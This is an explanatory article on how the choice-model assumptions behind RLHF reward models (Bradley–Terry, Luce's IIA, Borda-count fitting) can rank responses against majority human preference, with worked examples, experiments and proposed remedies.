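# How the assumptions in reward models can make RLHF favour responses people do not prefer

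## What does a reward model assume about how people choose?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which alone does not teach it to follow instructions or avoid false and harmful statements. Writing full rules for a good answer is close to impossible, but most people can look at two answers and say which is better. Developers collect many of these choices, use them to build a numerical score for answers, and train the model to give answers with higher scores.

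Developers convert people's choices into scores using a model of how people choose, which they took from psychology and statistics. Real choices differ from this model in several known ways, so an answer can score higher than another that most people prefer when they see the two together. In some constructed cases, an answer can score higher than one that everybody prefers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

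Training starts from a base policy, which is the language model before preference training. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions, and here the action is an answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made the base policy by training GPT-3 on example answers that hired contractors had written (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Three steps follow.

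The first step is to collect comparisons. Annotators read a prompt and a slate, the set of responses shown together, and mark the response they prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used slates of two. Annotators saw a Reddit post with a pair of summaries, and the team released about 65,000 of these comparisons. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The team then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of four gave 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36.

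Next, developers fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They usually build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs this number.

In the third step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The adjustment has a brake on it. Developers maximise

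average reward − (1/t) × KL(new model, base policy)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number t is the tilt strength, and a larger t weakens the brake. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it deters the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model trained. The choice of t matters a good deal for what follows, because at high tilt strength a small difference in score can move a large amount of probability.

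The method works well by the measure its developers chose. Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and those of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats reward modelling as a kind of voting, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this success on tasks where annotators largely agree, but describe difficulties on tasks where they do not.

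### The Bradley–Terry model

Fix a prompt and two responses, y and y'. The direct preference share, P(y over y'), is the share of annotators who choose y when they see only y and y'. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that this share depends on the two scores, r(y) and r(y'), and on nothing else, through the logistic function:

P(y over y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y'))))

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that annotators pick each one 50% of the time. A gap of 2.2 between the scores raises the higher-scoring response's share to 90%, and a gap of 4.6 raises it to 99%. The first score minus the second equals the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that an annotator picks the first response over the second.

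To fit the scores, developers add up a penalty, called the loss, over all the comparisons in the data. For a single comparison the loss is

ln(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

which is near zero when the preferred response already scores much higher, and grows steadily when it scores lower. Minimising the total is the same as choosing the scores under which the observed choices would have been most probable.

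Suppose 70% of annotators choose y over y', and write d for the gap r(y) − r(y'). The average loss per comparison is then 0.7 × ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.3 × ln(1 + exp(d)). Its slope at any d is the share that the formula predicts minus 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the predicted share is 70%, at d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The average loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a gap of zero and 0.95 for an overconfident gap of 3. The data determine only the gap, so scores of 0.85 and 0 fit exactly as well as 10.85 and 10. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point that comparisons can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level.

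With two responses, the model can match any preference share strictly between 0% and 100% by choosing the right score gap. With three, it may not be able to match every share. If 70% of annotators choose y over y' and 70% choose y' over y'', the two gaps add up to 1.69, so the formula predicts that about 84% will choose y over y''. If 84% do, three scores reproduce all three shares, and statisticians call the model correctly specified. If the true share is 60%, no set of scores reproduces all three, and the fitted scores can only approximate them. The number of shares grows faster than the number of gaps, so nine responses have 36 direct preference shares but only 8 independent gaps with which to match them.

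Some newer methods drop the separate reward network. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It still makes the same assumption about how people choose, because its loss comes from the same formula, with the reward rewritten in terms of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base policy's.

### Where the model came from

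The idea that choices reflect a hidden score is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each thing a person judges leaves a noisy impression on an inner scale, and that the person picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Halpern and colleagues trace part of its mathematics further back, to the logician Ernst Zermelo. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a similar rule for choices from larger sets. It leads to what economists call the logit model, in which the probability of choosing y from a slate is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over every response in the slate. With two responses, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

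Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the method into modern machine learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues compared the fitted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who is likely to win. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), at about the same time as a separate group led by Florian Böhm applied it to summarisation. Ziegler's annotators picked the best of four responses, and the team fitted the logit model to their picks. The summarisation work and InstructGPT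 built on this work.

### Five assumptions

Fitting one score per response to a pool of choices brings in five assumptions. They can fail separately.

1. Each response has one score. For a given prompt, a single number has to carry everything about the response that bears on the choice. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, lists what goes into that number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the way the interface framed the question. He adds that preferences drift over time and change with context, which a fixed score cannot reflect.

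2. Annotators are interchangeable and differ only by noise. If 30% of them choose y' over y, the model treats this as random error around one shared opinion.

3. The odds between two responses ignore the rest of the slate. Luce's name for this is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if annotators pick y twice as often as y' from one slate, they pick it twice as often from every slate that contains both. (The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the same name to a different condition, on the rankings of groups.)

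4. The preferences of the group form a consistent order. Scores are numbers, and numbers line up, so if y scores above y' and y' above y'', then y scores above y''. Majorities need not line up. Halpern and colleagues note that they can run in a circle even when each annotator has a perfectly consistent ranking.

5. The network can represent the right scores. A reward model does not keep a separate adjustable number for each response. It computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so that raising the score of one response shifts the scores of others.

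The data that developers usually collect cannot test the assumption about annotators. Suppose every annotator in one population would choose y over y' seven times out of ten if asked repeatedly, while in another population 70% of annotators always choose y and 30% always choose y'. If each person is asked once, both populations produce the same 70% share for y, the same loss and the same fitted reward gap of 0.85. But the Bradley–Terry formula describes individual annotators only in the first population.

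InstructGPT's trained annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy dropped only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out group, which indicates that a reward model can predict the choices of people outside its training data. This is weaker evidence that individual annotators are interchangeable, since five groups drawn from one screened pool may each contain the same mix of tastes. The team described the result as alignment to "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

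In early work, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. People still make occasional mistakes however large the difference between two clips, whereas the plain formula predicts that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference grows. This correction accounts for careless annotators, but not for annotators who disagree because their preferences differ.

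The assumption about slates matters only when annotators see more than two responses. Lambert observes that almost everyone in practice trains on pairs, but many of those pairs come from longer rankings, as they did for InstructGPT. When giving feedback on image generators, annotators usually pick one response from several.

### When the score contradicts the majority

A reversal is a case where the reward model scores y above y' although most annotators choose y' in a direct comparison. For example, if 60% choose y' over y but the fitted scores are 1.2 for y and 0.9 for y', training on those scores favours y, the less popular response, and does so more strongly as the tilt strength increases. It is debatable whether every reversal is a mistake, because the majority can be narrow and its members nearly indifferent.

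Reversals have more than one cause, and the causes need different remedies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey by independent researchers, distinguishes the error caused by turning pairwise preferences into single scores from the error caused by applying a reward model to responses unlike those in its finite training data.

The simplest reason a reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order is too little data. Suppose 70% of all annotators prefer y to y', but only five have compared them. There is a 16% chance that at least three of the five pick y', which would make the fitted score for y' higher than the score for y. With fifty-one annotators, the chance of a majority picking y' falls to about 0.14%, and it approaches zero as more annotators compare the same pair.

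Unfamiliar responses cause a subtler problem. As training goes on, the language model's answers look less and less like those the annotators compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. To test how much this matters, Ziegler and colleagues trained some models on comparisons gathered once, at the start, and others on comparisons gathered throughout training from the model's latest output. On summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the model trained on fresh comparisons 71% of the time, and the other model's summaries were often inaccurate. On a simpler task, continuing a story in a given style, fresh comparisons made almost no difference. More data is still the remedy, provided that it covers the answers the model now gives. The KL penalty also helps by slowing the change in those answers.

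If the logit model misdescribes how people choose, however, a larger sample only gives more precise estimates of the wrong scores. Theorists isolate this case by supposing that they know every direct preference share exactly and that each response can take any score, as if they had endless comparisons and an unlimited network. Any reversals that remain come from the assumptions about choice. The fifth assumption, about what the network can represent, needs separate treatment because a more flexible network could remove reversals that no number of comparisons would.

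All of these causes can act at once in a real reward model, and the cause of a reversal cannot be identified from the reversal alone. If the model is retrained with more comparisons of the same kind, a reversal caused by a small sample should fade, while one caused by a false assumption should persist or become more definite.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) used the term "perverse incentives" in *RLHF and IIA*, first posted in December 2023, to describe how a reward model that assumes IIA can reward a language model for responses that conflict with what people prefer. They proved that, for slates of three or more, this can persist as the number of comparisons grows without limit.

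## How can a similar third response flip the ranking of the first two?

Showing annotators more than two responses at once spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more responses, which is why Ziegler and colleagues used slates of four. But fitting the logit model directly to picks from larger slates relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). This assumption usually fails when a slate contains two similar responses, and the fitted scores can then rank a less popular response above a more popular one.

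### Luce's condition

Write P(y | S) for the share of annotators who choose y from the slate S. Luce's IIA requires that, for any two responses y and y' and any two slates S and T that contain both of them,

P(y | S) / P(y' | S) = P(y | T) / P(y' | T)

The logit model satisfies this for any scores. Both shares on the left have the same denominator, the sum of exp(r) over the slate, so it cancels and leaves exp(r(y) − r(y')), which does not depend on S. A developer who fits the logit model to one kind of slate therefore assumes that the same odds hold in every other kind.

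Random utility models build on Thurstone's idea of a noisy inner scale. They treat a response's value to an annotator as a score that everyone shares plus a personal part that varies between annotators. In the logit model, the personal parts are independent across responses and follow a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the logit model is the only random utility model that satisfies IIA. But independence is hard to defend for text. An annotator who likes one detailed answer more than most people do will probably also like a second one more than most people do, so the personal parts for the two answers are correlated.

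### Buses and pets

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection to IIA in 1960, and transport researchers know it as the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose that commuters split evenly between driving and taking a blue bus. The bus company then paints half its buses red, and no commuter cares about the colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the shares should become 50% for the car and 25% for each colour of bus. But IIA requires the car and the blue bus to keep equal shares, and the red bus is as popular as the blue one, so each option gets a third. This would mean that a third of drivers switch to the bus because of its colour.

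Xu and colleagues give a version for text. A language model tries to guess a person's favourite pet, and its possible messages are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so people offered "dog" and "cat" choose each one half the time, and the logit model gives both messages equal scores. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it should get the same score. The logit model then predicts that each message will be chosen a third of the time when all three are offered, but half the people would still choose "dog" and the cat-lovers would divide between "cat" and "feline".

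Almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it, so near-duplicates are easier to find among responses than among buses. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives an example with eleven equally valuable responses, of which ten paraphrase one another and one says something different. The logit formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 10/11. In RLHF, developers often fill a slate by sampling several times from the same language model, so slates commonly contain near-duplicates.

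### One slate, worked through

In the pet example, the logit model predicts choices from slates badly. The ranking can flip only when developers work in the other direction, fitting scores to choices from slates and then using those scores to infer which of two responses people prefer.

Xu and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which there are two types of response. 60% of annotators like only type 1, and the other 40% like only type 2. Annotators are indifferent between responses of the type they like, so they pick among them at random. Every slate contains the same three responses: y1 and y2, both of type 1, and y3, of type 2.

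The 60% who like type 1 divide evenly between y1 and y2, so y1 gets 30% of the choices and y2 gets 30%. The 40% who like type 2 have only one response to choose, so y3 gets 40%. The logit model can match these three shares exactly. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so

r(y3) − r(y1) = ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

and training on these scores favours type 2. If the annotators had compared only y1 and y3, 60% would have chosen y1, and the fitted gap would have been ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(3/2), or about 0.41, in favour of type 1. The second type-1 response has reversed the ranking by taking half of the first one's supporters. An election with two similar candidates and one dissimilar one can go wrong in the same way.

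A developer could not detect that IIA is false from either set of data alone. The logit model fits the shares of 30%, 30% and 40% perfectly, and it would also fit more slates of the same make-up. It fits the pairwise data perfectly too. In those data, 60% choose y1 over y3, 60% choose y2 over y3, and y1 and y2 tie, so the model scores y1 and y2 equally, each 0.41 above y3. The failure is detectable only by comparing the two sets of data, because scores fitted to the pairs predict shares of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% for the slate of three.

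The same arithmetic applies to a slate with any mix of the two types. Suppose a slate has m responses of type 1 and n of type 2, and a share p of annotators prefer type 1. Each type-1 response then gets p/m of the choices, and each type-2 response gets (1 − p)/n. Type 2 scores higher when (1 − p)/n > p/m, which simplifies to m/(m + n) > p, meaning that type 1's share of the slate is larger than its share of the annotators. In the slate of three, type 1 has two thirds of the places but only 60% of the annotators, so type 2 scores higher.

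The calculation assumes that people who like type 1 have no preference between y1 and y2. If they lean towards y1, so that the shares for y1, y2 and y3 are 45%, 15% and 40%, y1 scores 0.12 above y3. This order is correct, but the gap is smaller than the 0.41 that pairwise comparisons would give. The model ranks y2 wrongly, scoring it 0.98 below y3 although 60% of annotators would choose y2 over y3 in a direct comparison.

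### When the language model fills the slates

In practice nobody fixes the slates in advance. The base policy writes the responses, and the mix varies from one slate to the next. Let z be the share of type 1 in the base policy's output and K the number of responses in a slate. Xu and colleagues proved that, for K of three or more, type 2 ends up with the higher score, given enough data, whenever p < F(z), where

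F(z) = (z − z^K) / (1 − z^K − (1 − z)^K)

F(z) is the average share of type 1 among slates that contain both types. The average leaves out slates with only one type, because the model predicts that type for them whatever the scores are. So the condition applies, on average, the earlier rule that type 1 loses when it is over-represented relative to its supporters.

For pairs, a slate with both types must contain one of each. The numerator is z(1 − z) and the denominator is 2z(1 − z), so F is 1/2 for any z, and a type that most annotators like cannot fall below it. For slates of three, F simplifies to (1 + z)/3. The table gives F when 80% of the base policy's responses are of type 1, and how large z must be for a type that 60% of annotators like to get the lower score.

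| Responses per slate | F(z) at z = 0.8 | Value of z above which a 60% majority loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | none |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

A large enough majority also prevents the flip. As z approaches 1, F approaches (K − 1)/K, because nearly every mixed slate then has a single type-2 response. Slates of three sampled in this way can overturn a majority of up to two thirds, and slates of four can overturn one of up to three quarters. If 90% of annotators like a type, only slates of more than ten responses can overturn that majority.

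A better base policy makes the problem worse. If the base policy mostly writes the type of response that most people like, several popular responses often appear in the same slate and split the votes, while the unpopular response often stands alone. A base policy that wrote the popular type half the time would cause no reversal, since F(1/2) is 1/2 for every slate size. Developers who gather fresh comparisons during training, which otherwise helps, could therefore raise z from round to round and cause the ranking to reverse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

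Xu and colleagues simulated the process with 60% of annotators preferring type 1 (p = 0.6) and a language model that initially wrote type 1 80% of the time (z = 0.8), and averaged 100 runs. When trained on pairs, the model learned to write type 1 almost always once the dataset was large enough. With larger slates, it learned to write type 2 almost always. At these settings, F and p are both 0.60 for slates of three, so the fitted scores of the two types converge to a tie, and the proposition guarantees a failure only for slates of four or more. For slates of four, the best fit gives type 2 a score about 0.30 higher than type 1. The reward model would then predict that 43% of annotators choose type 1 over type 2 in a direct comparison, when 60% do.

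A lead of 0.30 is not large, but the trained model switches almost entirely to type 2, partly because the weight on reward in this set-up grows with the number of comparisons. The tilt strength therefore increases without limit, and a type with a lasting lead in score over the others eventually gets all the probability. DPO gives the same result because, with these data, it is equivalent to fitting the scores and then optimising them.

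The theory also assumes that annotators fall into two camps, with complete indifference within each. Real tastes are more graded. The sharp threshold depends on this simplification, but the direction of the error holds as long as people who like one response in a slate also tend to like its near-duplicate and split their choices between the two.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues trained two reward models on slates of different sizes to find out whether a real reward model makes the same error. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and sampled 200 responses each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, half for training and validation and half for testing. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly that he did not, while GPT-4 tended to add who he was, such as his role in the Manhattan Project.

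One training set had 800 pairs, each with one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response. The other had 800 slates of four, each with one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4. The team used GPT-4 in place of human annotators to pick a favourite from each slate. For 70% of the slates, on average, they told GPT-4 to suppose it was trying to learn more about the question, which typically led it to pick an informative response. For the other 30%, they asked for a concise answer, which typically led it to pick the one from GPT-3.5. The team built the reward model from XXS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained it for 150 steps on each dataset, averaged the results over three random seeds, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

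The simulated annotators chose a response from GPT-4 about 70% of the time with slates of either size, which violates IIA. Under IIA, if the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of one informative response, three informative responses should together have odds of 21 to 3 and receive 87.5% of the choices. They received about 70% because GPT-4, in its informative role, divided its picks among the three.

On average, each informative response in a slate of four therefore got about 23% of the choices, against 30% for the concise one. A logit model fit to those shares scores the concise response higher by ln(0.30/0.233), or about 0.25, so theory predicts a reversal, and the trained reward models showed one. The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's response higher. It agreed with the simulated annotator on about 70% of the test pairs, roughly the best possible without knowing which of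 the two requests GPT-4 had received. The reward model trained on slates of four tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing.

The illustration at the end of the experiment contains an error. Xu and colleagues describe an annotator who picks the concise response 2/5 of the time from a pair, and write that under IIA this would rise to 2/3 if the slate had three informative responses. It would instead fall to about 18%. The odds of picking the concise response over any one informative response are 2 to 3, so with three informative responses the concise one is picked 2/(2 + 3 + 3 + 3), or 2/11, of the time. The 2/3 figure is correct for the opposite inference, from slates to pairs. If 2/5 of annotators pick the concise response over three informative ones, and 1/5 pick each informative response, a logit model fitted to those slates predicts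 that the concise response will win 2/3 of direct comparisons. The reward model makes this inference, so the error affects the explanation but not the result.

The experiment shows that a neural reward model can make this error on realistic text, but gives little evidence of how often it does. Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts but publish figures for only one. With one concise response and three informative ones, type 1 has 75% of the places in the slate, so a reversal requires a majority smaller than 75%. The team chose 70%, close to that threshold. With 80%, the same slates should have produced the right ranking. The split between annotators came from giving one language model two instructions, so preferences within each group are probably more uniform than they would be among people. The team also did not train a language model on the reward model's scores. They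 presented the work as an oral at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference.

### Tests since then

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with human annotators choosing among language-model responses. There is older evidence on how people choose among other things, and some new evidence on how language models choose.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) summarises older evidence that adding an option to a set changes people's choice ratios in at least two ways. Under the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mainly from the options most like it, which is what happens to the two type-1 responses in the slate of three. Under the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, but not clearly worse than the rest, makes people more likely to choose the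 option that is clearly better than it. Suppose a slate contains a good detailed answer, a clumsier version of it and a concise answer. The similarity effect would take some votes from the good detailed answer, whereas the attraction effect would bring it more. Both effects violate IIA, but only the similarity effect produces the reversal that Xu and colleagues describe. Which effect is stronger when people compare chatbot answers is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how close in quality the near-duplicates are.

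Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial system that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They preregistered their hypotheses and made 299,463 calls asking Jev to classify customers' requests and news articles. In one condition, they added a paraphrase of the strongest rival to a list containing only the right label and that rival. Under IIA, the right label's probability should have fallen from 0.656 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.640. The paraphrase took most of its share from the rival, though it got only about a third of their joint share, where a perfect substitute would have got half. Adding an option similar to the rival also moved the odds towards the right label, which is the similarity effect, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of an attraction effect.

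For comparison, the same team tested a small open model called Kev-4B, which scores each option on its own and then converts the scores into probabilities. A reward model combined with the logit formula works the same way. Kev-4B's odds between the right label and the rival barely moved when the list changed, but adding a paraphrase of the rival lowered the right label's probability a lot, nearly as much as IIA predicts. A system that scores options separately follows IIA whatever data it trains on, so it cannot reproduce the choices of someone who treats near-duplicates as one option.

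Two other studies found that models violate IIA, but neither isolated the effect of near-duplicates. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested an open text classifier. It used IIA to predict the classifier's probabilities for longer lists from its answers to two-option questions. The predictions for the right answer missed the measured probability by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. The study did not control how similar the added options were, so it cannot show that similarity caused the errors. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to language models and found that their answers shifted when an unlikely option was removed. In its illustration, a model asked how important family is gives 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing "not at all important" changes these to 75% and 15%, so the odds fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

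These results matter for RLHF because developers often use language models as annotators. They are weak evidence about people, since a language model reads the whole list as part of its input and may react to its wording in ways that a human reader would not. A fairly simple direct test with people would have some annotators choose from pairs of responses, and others from the same pool choose from those pairs with near-duplicates of one response added. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025), for instance, offers suitable statistical tools for testing whether choices from sets of four are compatible with one fixed score per item.

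### Splitting slates into pairs

Comparing responses in pairs avoids this failure, so one remedy is to keep the larger slates and convert each choice into pairs before fitting the reward model. Xu and colleagues suggest that this heuristic could be more robust, but warn that it may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on what the annotators report.

If annotators only pick a winner, the natural way to turn their choice into pairs is to match the winner with each response it beat. Statisticians call the general practice rank breaking. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) uses it for data that obey IIA, where it recovers the right pairwise odds. Suppose each slate has one concise response and three informative ones, and 30% of annotators prefer concise answers while 70% prefer informative ones. Each time the concise response wins, it beats three informative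 ones, so there are 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 pairs per slate in which concise beats informative. Each time an informative response wins, it beats the concise one only once, and its other two wins are over informative responses, so there are only 0.7 pairs per slate in which informative beats concise. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs scores the concise response higher by ln(9/7), or about 0.25.

This is exactly the same wrong gap as the one from fitting the logit model to the slates directly, because the conversion repeats the original error. A concise response that wins gets credit for beating three opponents, although the annotator expressed a single preference for brevity over detail. When the base policy fills the slates and their make-up varies, the two methods give slightly different gaps, but both reverse the ranking under the same condition, p < F(z).

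With full rankings, an annotator who likes concise answers ranks the concise response above the other three, and one who likes informative answers ranks it below them. Splitting every ranking into all its pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, gives an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 pairs per ranking for the concise response and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 against it. This 30 to 70 ratio matches the direct preference shares because every annotator contributes the same number of comparisons between the two types, whichever type they like.

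| What the annotator reports on a slate of one concise and three informative responses | Pairs won by concise | Pairs won by informative | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response only | 0.9 | 0.7 | concise ahead by 0.25 |
| Best two, in order | 0.9 | 1.4 | informative ahead by 0.44 |
| Full ranking | 0.9 | 2.1 | informative ahead by 0.85 |
| Best and worst only | 0.3 | 0.7 | informative ahead by 0.85 |

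If annotators rank only their best two responses, the order is correct again here, but the gap is about half its correct size. If they instead report only their best and worst responses, comparing those two gives the correct gap for much less work than a full ranking. This may not hold outside this constructed case, where an annotator's worst response is always of the type they dislike. A real annotator's worst response may be the one with a mistake in it.

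The statistical literature on slates mostly recommends fitting the whole ranking of K responses at once, rather than splitting it into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs as InstructGPT did. The Plackett–Luce model does this by applying the logit formula repeatedly, as if the annotator picked a favourite from the slate, then a favourite from what remained, and so on. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge on the true scores as the data grow, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rankings. It also shows that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient with large samples, meaning that its estimates vary less around the truth.

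The proof assumes that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which assumes IIA at every step. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) makes the same assumption and uses it to extract K/2 independent comparisons from each ranking of K responses. It also notes that developing models of slate choices better suited to RLHF remains an interesting problem.

The recommendation can go wrong when annotators fall into two camps. If 70% of annotators like informative answers and rank the concise one last, fitting the Plackett–Luce model to their rankings of the same slates of four gives the informative response a lead of about 1.37. The model then predicts that about 80% would choose it in a pair, while splitting the rankings into pairs gives the true 70%. If only 45% like informative answers and 55% like concise ones, the pair split correctly puts the concise response ahead, but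 the Plackett–Luce fit puts the informative response ahead by about 0.19. In this calculation the error favours the type with more copies in the slate, the opposite of what happens when annotators report only a winner. Fitting the whole ranking is more precise when IIA holds but less reliable here, and a developer cannot tell from precision alone which situation applies.

Full rankings also take more work. The annotator has to place every response, including those in the middle that differ very little, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice not to ask people to compare more than seven things at once. Some of the slates for InstructGPT had nine. Splitting rankings into pairs can also give worse results, at least in experiments without people. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by DPO on pairs taken from rankings of the best two responses in each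 slate. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini preferred this model's answers to reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo 38% of the time, against 40% for ordinary DPO. After a correction for length, the figures were 33% and 41%. Fitting the logit model to the winner of each slate gave 48% before the correction and 41% after it, the same as ordinary DPO's corrected figure.

Those experiments could not have shown a reversal, however, because the feedback came from another reward model, which gives each response one fixed score. Similar responses cannot split the vote when there is only one scorer, so in a slate with two similar good responses and one worse one, the worse one loses. With human annotators who disagree, the slate method that scored best in these experiments might do the most harm.

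### Choice models that allow for similarity

The remaining remedy is to keep the slates and replace the logit model with one that accounts for near-duplicates. Dropping IIA is not enough by itself. Tang and Feng got their best results with a model called Mallows-RMJ, in which a response's chance of being picked depends only on its position in an overall ranking of the slate. Adding a response between two others changes the odds between them, so the model does not satisfy IIA. But when the choice shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, its best-fitting ranking still puts the type-2 response first.

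The standard repair in economics is the nested logit, which *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) traces to Moshe Ben-Akiva and Daniel McFadden in the 1970s. Similar options go into a group, or nest. The chooser picks a nest and then picks an option within it. In its usual form, the weight of a nest is

(sum of exp(r/λ) over its members)^λ

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary logit. As λ approaches 0, a nest of exact duplicates counts the same as a single response, so a second colour of bus draws no one out of their car.

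In the slate of three, y1 and y2 form one nest with weight 2^λ × exp(r(y1)), and y3 is alone in another. Matching the 60% of annotators who choose from the first nest requires

r(y1) − r(y3) = ln(3/2) − λ ln 2

With λ = 1 the gap is −0.29, the same reversal as in the plain logit fit. With λ near 0 it is about 0.41, the gap from direct comparisons. The sign changes at λ ≈ 0.58, so a partial allowance for similarity can be enough to rank type 1 first again. But every value of λ fits the three choice shares exactly, so no number of slates with this make-up can identify the right one. Developers would need choices from slates of different sizes, including pairs, and a rule for grouping similar responses. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* describes RLHF with a nested logit as, to its authors' knowledge, an open direction.

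## Can the ranking go wrong when annotators compare only pairs?

The ranking can still go wrong. Comparing pairs stops similar responses from splitting the vote within a slate, but with three or more types of response, the scores may be unable to match, for every pair, the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other. The best-fitting scores can then rank a response above one that most annotators prefer, because the fit follows an old voting rule, the Borda count.

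### The fit ranks responses by Borda score

For each prompt, developers sample a pool of responses to compare, usually from the base policy. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the pool. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it.

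Suppose that developers have endless comparisons and that each response can take any score. Write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula, and let z be a response drawn from the pool. The slope of the average loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]

At the minimum this slope is zero for every response, so

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

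The left side is y's actual win rate against the pool, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. Fitting therefore matches each response's overall win rate, but it can get the win rates against particular responses wrong. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

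Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Zermelo and note that several later authors, including Bradley and Terry, rediscovered it. Zermelo and these later authors all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the preference shares. Under that assumption the ranking does not go wrong, because the response with the higher score wins more than half of the direct comparisons. According to the same survey, Anderson and colleagues (2009) came closest to the general statement, which holds for any preference shares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved it for RLHF, with each response equally likely to appear in a comparison.

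The theorem applies only when the best-fitting scores are finite. If one response loses every comparison, lowering its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on scores far from zero, which keeps the solution finite and preserves the Borda order.

### Red, blue and green

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which the Borda order contradicts a majority. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue therefore beats each of the other colours 60% to 40% in a direct comparison.

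Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, because all five people prefer it to green and two prefer it to blue. Blue wins 6, three against red and three against green. Green wins 2. If the pool has equal amounts of each colour, the best-fitting scores put red 0.31 above blue and 1.55 above green. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only 40% do.

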